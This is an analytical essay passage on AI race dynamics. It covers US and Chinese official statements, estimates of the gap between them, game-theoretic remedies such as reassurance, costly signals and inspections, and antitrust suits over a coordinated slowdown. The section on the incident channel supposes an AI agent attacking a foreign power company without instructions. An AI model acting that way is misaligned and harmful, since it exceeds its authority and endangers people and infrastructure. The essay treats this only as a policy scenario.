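The founders of AI companies have often distrusted one another. OpenAI's founders started it partly because they didn't trust Google. When Musk asked for majority ownership in 2017, the other founders refused because it would have given him sole control of the technology. The Decoder reports that at about the same time, Brockman and Sutskever questioned why Altman wanted so much to be chief executive and told him that his stated reasons kept changing. Amodei and several colleagues later left to found Anthropic, Musk founded xAI, and Sutskever left to start a company devoted to safe superintelligence.

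Each departure added a competitor, and in the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more competitors mean less safety. DeepMind had tried to stop the first of these new competitors, OpenAI. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Altman's warning to Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI "to try to kill it". DeepMind may have seen this as an ordinary contest for staff, but Altman took it as evidence of a hostile rival, much as in the spiral model.

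These founders may have overrated how careful they were compared with their rivals. They were not necessarily overconfident about winning, and some expected to lose.

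## What governments and publics believe about who is ahead

Several company leaders who want slower AI development attach a condition about China that only governments can meet. Whether the US and Chinese governments would hold back depends partly on who each thinks is ahead and what each expects to lose by coming second. Their plans and speeches are the main public evidence of these beliefs, although officials also use them to impress voters and rivals.

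### An American lead that is always in danger

American politicians wanted to beat China at AI before they talked about general AI. Mateusz, a researcher at the think tank Convergence Analysis, notes that a 2020 House Armed Services Committee report recommended focusing on winning "the AI race." In 2023 Sam Altman told the Senate that regulation might slow American industry and let China make faster progress. It was often unclear whether such warnings were about more than ordinary economic competition.

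Mateusz dates the change to 2024. That year, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* that advanced AI would bring a "decisive economic and military advantage". In November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commissioners cited no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking AGI for that purpose. Arthur Compton's 1942 warning about a German bomb also cited no supporting evidence.

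The Trump administration made winning the AI race its official policy. In the opening of the July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House described a race for "global dominance" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). It predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Later in the plan, it wrote that the United States already led in data centers, computing hardware and models.

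Trump has often claimed that the United States is ahead while warning of what would happen if it lost its lead. On September 13, 2026, he told reporters that the country was ahead and that "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). On September 29, he said that the race would have only a winner and a loser (the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, *Трамп заявил, что США и Китай ведут гонку за лидерство*, 2026). In a CBS interview broadcast on November 8, he said that America was "leading number one" and that if it didn't have the technology, China would, which would put America at "an unbelievable disadvantage" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*).

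A government can believe without contradiction that it is ahead and that it might be overtaken. Together, these beliefs give it a reason to hurry whatever the size of the gap. A large lead is worth protecting, a small one is in danger, and a country that has fallen behind must catch up. An official who reasons this way won't slow down just because someone produces a better estimate of who is ahead.

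Other American officials have talked more about the consequences of losing than about the odds of winning. Vice President JD Vance has worried that a pause would leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that a country behind on AI would fall behind in everything else. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went furthest, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Arbel and Tokson report. Hegseth's statement expresses almost nothing but fear of falling behind, since he accepts that haste is dangerous and makes no claim about who will win.

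Trump doesn't seem to think the danger from AI is large. According to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, when a CBS interviewer mentioned executives who see a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity, he answered that the risk was less real than people claim and could be managed. A president who believes this could keep racing without being overconfident about winning or especially afraid of China. In the worked game in the section on theories of war, a side that put the risk of catastrophe low enough would race even against a rival that had paused.

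### What Washington would accept

Trump told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. On September 14, Vance had similarly called for rules that would address the risks while keeping the country ahead (IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026)). Both statements sound like fear of falling behind. A limit that also bound China should meet Trump's condition, since it would not let China pull ahead.

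But Trump rejected that kind of limit less than two weeks later. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, he opposed any form of global regulation that might control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He argued that nobody should destroy AI's enormous potential, though he admitted that it had some bad elements that needed careful handling.

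Fear of China doesn't explain this refusal very well. The restraint test from the first section can't show whether Trump expects to win, wants the technology whatever China does, or distrusts international rules. But his refusal suggests that a Chinese offer of restraint alone would not get this administration to slow down.

### What Beijing says it wants

Chinese leaders have described their country as behind. In its 2017 AI plan, China's State Council acknowledged a gap with developed countries in basic theory, algorithms and high-end chips, and set a goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo to face up to the gap and redouble its efforts. American leaders agree that the United States is ahead, and leaders in both countries conclude that their own country should go faster.

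China and its competitors may be pursuing different goals. Mateusz found no clear official statement, as of early 2025, on whether China would pursue AI that could dominate the world. He concluded that the Communist Party treated AI as one priority among many and was mostly interested in particular applications. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits this reading. Its main targets are for AI devices and agents to be in use across more than 70% of their potential market by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

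Chinese companies have been more explicit than the government about pursuing advanced AI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive announced in September 2025 that the company was working toward superintelligence. The government could benefit from this work without sharing the companies' goals, and it could take over a successful project later. Its public plans and speeches would also be a poor guide if it had decided to race in secret. Trump told CBS that Xi was fully committed to AI, but that could equally mean using AI in factories and phones or trying to build superintelligence.

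China's chip purchases may be better evidence of what it believes than its speeches. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they could get with a license, because China was trying to build its own chip industry (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He thought that industry was "probably many years behind". A government that expected one country to win everything within a year or two would probably buy every good chip it could. Ordering few makes more sense if Beijing is preparing for a long competition and fears depending on a supplier that could cut it off.

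The evidence isn't conclusive, because Chinese companies can also rent computing power in data centers abroad, and the orders may reflect government instructions more than what developers want. But if Bessent is right about the orders, China is accepting slower progress now in return for independence later.

The table compares what the two governments have said.

| Statement | Lead claimed | What would follow from slowing | Condition for holding back |
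|---|---|---|---|
| White House AI Action Plan, July 2025 | The United States leads in data centers, hardware and models | Another country could set the standards and gain the benefits | None |
| Trump on CBS, November 2026 | The United States is "number one" | China would have the technology and America would be at a great disadvantage | Guardrails must not put America in "a deep second position" |
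| Trump at APEC, November 2026 | The United States leads the world | The world could lose AI's potential | He rejects any global regulation |
| State Council plan, 2017 | China is behind but aims to lead by 2030 | Not discussed | None |
| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | China is behind | The gap would remain | None, though he wants AI to be safe and controllable |

### How Beijing answered the calls for a slowdown

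When American executives called for a slower pace of AI development in September 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Beijing also compared the calls to a Cold War playbook. TechRadar reported both responses in its article *Pacing the Frontier*.

Dario Amodei's essay had given Beijing a reason to object. He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, and he wanted a slowdown that would preserve the American lead. To a Chinese official, that could look like a request to stay behind. The smaller AI companies that opposed a freeze had a similar complaint. Beijing's answer therefore doesn't show whether it would reject a limit that let it catch up, and it isn't evidence that China expects to win.

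The US government wasn't offering a slowdown either. On September 24, before meeting Xi at the White House, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). If Trump described Xi's position correctly, both leaders preferred continued development to new limits. That is closer to deadlock than to a stag hunt, in which each side would prefer mutual limits but only if it trusted the other to keep them. But neither leader had to say what he would do if the other made a limit easy to verify.

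### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments did agree on something more modest, a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, and the Chinese State Council called it AI.

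On November 10, Bessent described the purpose as preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but warned against illusions about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). If an AI agent in one country attacked a power company in the other without instructions, for example, the first government could use an incident channel to explain that it had not ordered the attack before the second retaliated, but the channel would not slow the development of such agents.

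Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no AI should launch a major military operation without a human involved. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment in 2024, that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

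This promise does little to slow either country, and Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview, he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models that attackers were using. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had moved to tighten restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centers. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

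The chip dispute fits the spiral model better than the talks do. American officials present the restrictions as self-protection, but Beijing sees them as a reason to build a separate chip industry and to threaten American supplies of minerals. Washington will then see that industry as preparation for a longer contest. The restrictions give each government new evidence of the other's hostility, although the talks may help them avoid misreading an accident.

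### How far behind China is

Measurements support the shared belief that American models lead, but they put the lead in months. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models by about four months. Epoch was comparing types of model, not countries, though people often treat its estimate as the gap between the countries because Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models. The UK's AI Security Institute found two Chinese models four to seven months behind, an estimate that covers only cyber tasks. Amodei's figure, from the previous section, was that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

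Such comparisons can miss unreleased models. Anthropic held Mythos back for months, so the American lead may be longer than it appears from public models. A Chinese model can also do well on tests partly because its developer copied an American one. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. A company that trains on another's answers may catch up quickly without being able to build the next model first.

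People had badly misjudged the gap before. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step, only four months after OpenAI introduced its first such model. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, and Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. Investors were reacting to DeepSeek's low reported costs as well as its speed, so the fall in Nvidia's value is only a rough measure of how large they had thought the lead was.

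American officials did not decide to slow down when they learned that the country's lead was short. Six months later, the White House published a plan called "Winning the Race". The discovery resembled the shock of the first Soviet atomic test, when complacency gave way to alarm. But it probably wasn't the main cause of the new policy, because Trump had canceled Biden's safety reporting rules a week before the markets reacted to the news.

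### Why a lead in months is not a chance of winning

Suppose two countries are trying to build the same system and whoever finishes first wins. The leader expects to finish four months before the other, but neither can be sure of its own date. The table shows the leader's chance of winning if each country's finish date follows an independent bell curve centered on its expected date. A typical error of 12 months means a country has about a two-in-three chance of finishing within 12 months of its expected date.

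| Typical error in each side's date | Leader's chance with a 4-month lead | Leader's chance with a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 83% | 95% |
| 12 months | 59% | 66% |
| 24 months | 55% | 58% |

A four-month lead is a large advantage if AGI is close and its timing is predictable, but if AGI is years away, the leader's chance of winning is little better than even. Two officials could therefore accept Epoch's estimate of the US lead and still disagree widely about who will win. The one who thinks AGI is near should be more confident in the United States.

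The calculation also assumes that the trailing side can finish without copying the leader. If Chinese developers could only copy American work, they might stay four months behind indefinitely and have almost no chance of coming first, though an important discovery of their own could put them ahead in a month. A four-month gap would also matter more if the leader's AI began to do most of the research, because each month would then bring more progress.

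Building AGI first may not mean winning, either. Mateusz notes that the United States failed to get its way in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite being far more powerful than its opponents. He doubts that a realistic lead in AI would let it impose its will on China without unacceptable losses. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of building AGI first, but the first country to build it has only a 30% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The United States would then have a 24% chance of gaining that advantage, and the most likely result is that no country would.

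The estimates of the gap are also relevant to Trump's fear of "a deep second position". If China is four months behind and continues at its present pace, an American pause of six months would leave the United States two months behind, and a pause of 16 months would leave it a year behind. The real loss might be smaller, because Chinese developers who rely on copying would probably slow down once they had nothing new to copy. But even two months could matter a great deal if AI were rapidly improving itself. Trump's fear is reasonable if the United States alone pauses for a long time, but a short delay for safety tests would not have the same effect.

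### Do the two sides' expectations add up to more than 100%?

No published survey seems to have asked both Americans and Chinese how likely each country is to win, with the same definition of winning. Without one, nobody can add the two sides' estimates together to test for mutual optimism. The official texts don't provide these estimates either. Trump talks as though he expects to win but gives no probability, and China's 2030 target is an ambition that its leaders may privately think they are unlikely to achieve.

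The available polls don't measure who the public thinks is ahead. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group that promotes technological competition with China, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Another 9% preferred to develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules. Public demand is therefore unlikely to be pushing Washington to hurry, though people might answer differently if the question mentioned losing to China.

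Chinese people are more enthusiastic about AI than Americans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans, though online surveys in China tend to reach people who are richer, more urban and better educated than average. A person can like AI products without expecting China to build AGI first, so the survey isn't evidence of overconfidence about winning. It does suggest that the Chinese government would face less public pressure to slow down than the US government, as far as public pressure matters there.

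Even matching polls could mislead if they only asked people to pick a winner. Suppose 55% of Americans pick America and 55% of Chinese pick China. The shares add up to 110%, which looks like mutual optimism. But if the people who pick their own country give it a 60% chance on average, and the rest give it 30%, each public gives its own country a 46.5% chance on average, and the two averages add up to 93%. A useful survey would ask for the probability that each country reaches a specific achievement by a given date, and allow for the possibility that neither does.

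It would also need to reach the people who make decisions. Most of the public has no influence over a training run, and a few dozen officials and executives may hold very different views. Decision-makers also have strong reasons not to answer honestly, the same ones Fearon gave for states hiding their strength.

### Whether it is a race at all

Arbel and Tokson argue that asking who will win is a mistake, because knowledge about AI leaks so quickly that a leader's speed helps its rivals catch up. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it kept the method secret, but competitors still learned from the release that the approach worked and where to concentrate. On this view, a country that comes second loses some months of advantage, which is much less than American politicians fear.

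They also argue that talk of a race can create one, because political speeches can help start the kind of spiral Jervis described. Race talk also gives companies an excuse to neglect safety. In 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, found little evidence that China was in a race for superintelligence and warned that American claims about one could become self-fulfilling.

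People who think the contest is real can accept much of this. A rival's progress can be dangerous even if the rival isn't seeking world domination, and Bessent's example was cyberattacks that are already happening. John Strand, the owner of a security company, told TechRadar that the two largest economic and military powers have enormous incentives to keep moving, whatever they call the competition. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on AI that improves itself, which might make a lead of a few months permanent before any knowledge could leak.

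Arbel and Tokson reply that self-improvement will probably run into shortages of hardware and electricity, which would give competitors time to catch up. They admit that some technological leads last. The makers of stealth aircraft and of the machines that print the most advanced chips have stayed ahead for decades, because those products require enormous investment and skills that are hard to copy. The United States is also trying to deny chips to China. The critics' argument is stronger for models than for the hardware that models need.

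China's position on racing may also have changed since the critics examined it. Mateusz was describing early 2025, and he expected an American push for AGI to provoke a similar Chinese effort. The White House has since made dominance its stated goal and tightened the chip restrictions. Chinese statements from before those steps are good evidence that the 2024 commission had not proved its case, but they can't show what Beijing has decided since.

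## Whether sobering estimates or reassurance would slow a race

The natural remedy for a race driven by overconfidence is a sobering estimate, which lowers an actor's inflated belief in its chance of winning. For a race driven by fear, it is reassurance, meaning credible evidence that a rival will hold back or that losing the lead will not be ruinous. This pairing is sensible but leaves out whether the actor is ahead or behind. The table shows how each remedy might affect four kinds of actor.

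| Actor | An accurate estimate of its chances | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident leader | May make it willing to sign a pact, or make it hurry if there is no pact to sign | May tempt it to exploit its rival's restraint |
| Frightened leader | Calms it if it overrated its rival, but otherwise confirms its fear | Helps if it believes the evidence |
| Hopeful laggard | May make it give up or gamble | Has little effect until it learns the true odds, then makes giving up easier |
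| Frightened laggard | Confirms that it is behind | Helps most if it limits what the laggard would lose |

### When an accurate estimate backfires

An overconfident leader that learns its true odds may become willing to sign an enforceable pact. But if nobody offers one, it keeps racing at a 5% danger in the worked game from the section on theories of war. It has also learned that its lead is small, so fear of falling behind replaces its overconfidence. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a small lead takes fewer safety precautions.

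How a laggard responds to a sobering estimate of its chances depends on what it can still try. Suppose a safe win scores 1, losing scores 0 and a disaster scores −1. The laggard can test its system carefully, or skip the tests and accept a 20% risk that a win ends in disaster. It thinks its chance of winning is 40% with the tests and 45% without them, so testing appears to have the higher expected score (0.40 against 0.27). Its real chances are 10% with the tests and 25% without them. Once it learns this, skipping the tests has the higher expected score (0.15 against 0.10).

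Whether the laggard then gambles or drops out depends on how much staying in the race reduces its payoff. If staying reduces it by 0.20, the laggard drops out. But if losing is as bad as a disaster, at −1, gambling is 0.40 better than dropping out before subtracting that 0.20, so the laggard gambles. The same news therefore makes a laggard drop out if it has little to lose and gamble if it is afraid of losing.

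A laggard that loses hope might also attack. Katzke and Futerman list three conditions under which the United States could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war. One is that China thinks its chance of winning is good enough that it needn't attack American data centers. On this view, some optimism on the losing side helps keep the peace, and a sobering estimate could remove that optimism.

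Accurate information is safest when a leader is afraid because it has overestimated its rival. Satellite photographs, for example, ended American fears of a missile gap by showing that the Soviet Union did not have the missiles officials had feared, although the American build-up continued. The officials did not need to believe in Soviet goodwill to be reassured.

### When reassurance backfires

An actor may also take advantage of reassurance. In the worked game, a side that knows its rival has paused still races if the danger is 5%, but not if it is 20%. Proof that a rival is holding back therefore slows only an actor that takes the danger seriously.

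A numerical example from Katzke and Futerman shows how reassurance could work. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it doesn't build, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with its own survival would build. If inspections convinced it that the chance of a Chinese project was only 5%, it would stop. In this example, the choice doesn't depend on how likely the United States thinks it is to win.

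An offer of restraint is unlikely to reassure rivals if it also protects the lead of the side making it. Amodei proposed a slowdown that aimed to preserve the American lead, and the Chinese state newspaper China Daily called it a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

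### What makes reassurance believable

Andrew Kydd, who turned the spiral model into a formal game, argued that an actor can prove it is trustworthy with a costly signal, a gesture that involves enough sacrifice to deter an actor planning to cheat but not an honest one. His main historical case is the end of the Cold War. In 1988, for example, Mikhail Gorbachev announced a cut of half a million troops from the Soviet armed forces, which a leader preparing to attack Western Europe would have been reluctant to make.

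The worked game shows how large a sacrifice such a signal must involve. Suppose an honest actor thinks the danger is 20%, so a signal that turns mutual racing into a mutual pause raises its score by 1.80. A dishonest actor thinks the danger is 5% and plans to race once its rival stops. Fooling the rival would raise the dishonest actor's score from −0.45 to 0.50, a gain of 0.95. A signal that lowers the sender's score by between 0.95 and 1.80 is therefore worth sending only for the honest actor. If the rival has only a 60% chance of pausing in response, the range falls to between 0.57 and 1.08.

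Real signals are rarely so clear. The next table starts with a side that thinks its rival is 30% likely to be trustworthy, and uses Bayes' rule to update that belief after four kinds of evidence. When the danger is 20%, the side will pause only if it is at least 44% sure that its rival is trustworthy.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it from a trustworthy rival | Chance of seeing it from an untrustworthy rival | Trust afterwards |
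|---|---|---|---|
| A public promise to slow down | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| A long, visible delay | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| A clean report from inspectors who catch 30% of cheats | 90% | 70% | 36% |
| A clean report from inspectors who catch 90% of cheats | 90% | 10% | 79% |

In this example, promises and weak inspections don't build enough trust for a pause. The delay has to be a sacrifice that others can see, so an AI company would need outsiders to confirm that it had postponed a training run. These could be the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit.

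Signals and inspections show what an actor is doing now, but not what it will do after it wins. Limiting how much the loser can lose directly addresses the fear of what the winner will do, if the winner can't later remove the limit.

### Promises about the prize

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A leader that believed the promise would have less reason to cut corners, because OpenAI would help it instead of trying to overtake it.

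But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to qualify for the promised help. A company that overrates its own caution, as in Tan's saviour premium, may never find a rival that deserves it. The promise also requires nothing of OpenAI until a rival qualifies, so it is a weak signal. OpenAI has never announced that a rival qualified, and nobody knows what it would do if one did.

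Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed the windfall clause in 2020. A company that signed it would promise to give away a large share of its profits if AI ever made them enormous, say more than 1% of the world's economic output. Signing early would cost little because no company expects such profits soon.

How much the clause would slow a race depends on who receives the payment. In the first section's 90–10 race, an actor with logarithmic utility and a 20% chance of winning valued racing at 16% and holding back at 5%. If the winner must give 20 points of its share to its rival whether or not the rival raced, racing is worth 36% and holding back 25%. The actor still races, though racing adds less to its utility than before. If the winner owes the 20 points only to a rival that held back, racing is worth 16% and holding back 25%, so the actor holds back.

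The Oxford proposal would use the money to benefit humanity, which might reassure a rival country's citizens but would not keep a rival company in business. No leading AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. The closest real example was OpenAI's limit on investors' returns, which it set at 100 times the investment for its first backers, with anything above that going to its nonprofit. OpenAI dropped the limit when it restructured in 2025, before it had any profits to share. This illustrates the commitment problem Fearon describes, because a rival could not have counted on OpenAI to keep its promise.

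### Technology in return for restraint

A leader could also give a laggard technology in exchange for not racing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states whose research brings steady benefits, occasional accidents that hurt both, and perhaps a transformative AI that one of them will reach first. In the bargain it studies, the laggard stops its research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

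If the laggard stops racing in exchange for the leader's technology, the leader is certain to finish first, the laggard gets technology without paying to develop it, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. Cash would not work as well, because a leader paying in installments could stop once the laggard was too far behind to threaten it, and a laggard paid all at once could keep the money and continue racing. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats.

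The size of the gap matters for both remedies. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both sides accept the bargain when the leader is two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake. At three or more, the leader sees too little threat to share anything. Both states in the model know the gap, but the example suggests that misjudging it could prevent a deal. If the real gap is two, a laggard that thinks it is one would refuse a deal that suits it, and so would a leader that thinks it is three. An accurate estimate would help with either of these overconfident states, because a bargain that suits both sides is available.

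Raising the stakes of transformative AI can make the bargain easier to reach, since the leader then has more to fear from a race it might lose. But the bargain fails if the ordinary benefits of research are so high that neither side will give them up, which may be true of commercial AI today.

This is the only device of the three with a substantial precedent. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to seek them and received help with civilian nuclear power. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have. American protection of allies also explains some of that restraint, and critics worry that the civilian help spread weapons technology. States have not tried such a bargain for advanced AI. Washington is doing the opposite, restricting China's access to chips rather than offering it in exchange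 for restraint.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* applies part of the same idea domestically. It would protect leading laboratories from antitrust liability when they cooperate on security, provided they regularly release capable models for anyone to download. Regular releases might reassure smaller companies that fear a slowdown would shut them out, but the proposal doesn't call for those companies to slow down.

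### Whether rivals could keep a pact

Katzke and Futerman make the case that states could cooperate even with imperfect inspections. In their game, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2 and the one that held back gets 0 (the paper's table fits its text only if the second state's payoff comes first). If *p* is the chance that the other state will hold back, restraint is the better choice when

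10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*),

which works out to *p* > 11%. A state would need very little trust to cooperate. Like Brundage, Katzke and Futerman think that the necessary data centers would be hard to hide. States could reduce the secrets that inspectors might learn by keeping those data centers separate from the ones running military AI.

The threshold is low because of the payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need to be 50% sure that the other would hold back. If holding back alone were worth −9, because it left a state at its rival's mercy, the threshold would be 56% even if mutual restraint were still worth 10. Katzke and Futerman describe being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case for a state. They can reply that a race might lead to war or an uncontrollable AI, which would be about as bad, so mutual racing should score much lower too. The disagreement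 depends on how dangerous each government thinks the technology is.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the strongest reasons to doubt that inspectors would catch enough cheating. Inspectors can see chips and data centers but not better algorithms, and DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials partly because it needed less hardware. Progress could come too suddenly for anyone to respond, and from any of a dozen or more laboratories. Spying on a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would be harder if developers could train the most advanced systems on less hardware or spread the work across many sites.

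AI Frontiers directs these objections at a plan called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would sabotage any rival that came close to superintelligence. The objections are weaker against a pact. Suppose a state is 95% sure that its rival is complying, and its inspectors catch 90% of cheats but raise a false alarm 10% of the time. When an alarm sounds, there is a 68% chance that the rival is innocent. A state that responded with sabotage would usually be attacking a rival that had kept its word, whereas a state in a pact could stay in and investigate, because 68% is well above the 44% chance of compliance it needs in the worked game.

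Breakout, in which one side suddenly abandons the pact and races ahead, is a harder problem. In a stag hunt, neither side has a reason to do this while the danger stays high. But a pause is meant to make AI safer, and in the worked game the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma once the danger falls below 10%. Successful safety research would then give each side a new reason to cheat. A durable agreement would therefore have to settle how the parties resume development and who gets what.

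In his September essay, which WKAR quotes, Amodei says an agreement with China must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be limited enough that cheating "would not be militarily existential". The second kind could work with imperfect inspections. If the United States is six months ahead and would discover cheating within two months, it can survive being cheated. China would have no such lead, so it might need more intrusive inspections than the United States would.

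### Antitrust law

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back, which makes it harder for AI companies to reassure each other about their pace. Public statements that build trust between rivals can also be used as evidence against them. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement to slow down when their leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, and that the agreement makes the subscriptions less valuable. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the complaint also cites the July statement by AI company employees as evidence that the coordination started earlier.

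According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

The case is at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). On November 16, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI split off. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the companies broke the law. Four days earlier, nonprofits had sued the same four companies and Meta in a California state court for the opposite reason, seeking a freeze on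 the development of advanced AI, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026).

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need an exemption to begin. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would keep competitors out. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports both his remark and a more welcoming one from Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division. Woodward offered to meet any leading laboratory with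 a concern.

AI companies can probably share technical warnings without violating antitrust law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could usually exchange information about cyberattacks, and Mondaq suggests that statement as a model. But the statement doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, though many wanted the agencies to publish guidance. One cited *Professional Engineers* (1978), in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its members had to avoid competitive bidding to protect public safety.

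Companies can therefore offer reassurance most safely by acting alone or by following a law that binds everyone. Amodei wrote in November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) notes that there were no new laws eleven weeks after his first essay.

### Acting without knowing the motive

A policymaker who can't tell whether hope or fear is driving a race should avoid publishing a ranking of the competitors on its own. In the earlier mathematical models, revealing capabilities could make a race safer or more dangerous, and the laggard in the example above took more risks when it learned the truth. It is better to arrange an enforceable limit, and a share for those who respect it, before releasing the estimates. The overconfident actor in the first section would have stopped racing once it learned its true chance, because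 holding back would have left it with 25%. If holding back had left it with only 5%, the estimate would not have changed its decision.

The share should go only to actors that hold back, because if losing is harmless for everyone, the result can be deadlock, as in the worked game. Inspectors can also help by telling rivals whether a company or country is complying, but not how far along it is. This would give a frightened leader the assurance it needs without revealing to a laggard that it is behind and has a reason to gamble.

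Information about the danger is less likely to backfire than information about who is ahead, because in the worked game even a side certain of winning prefers a mutual pause once the danger passes 10%. Governments could compare results from common safety tests, building on the exchange of testing methods that American officials expect from the dialogue with China. But a pause would be harder to sustain if the tests showed that AI was safer than people feared.

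Lawmakers can set limits for every leading developer without knowing whether overconfidence or fear drives them. The limits would bind an overconfident company that would have refused a voluntary pact, and a fearful company would know that its rivals had to obey them too. In their November memo, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI could surpass people, which laboratories could exceed only after proving their safeguards. No legislature can impose such limits on countries, so an overconfident government would still have to be persuaded.

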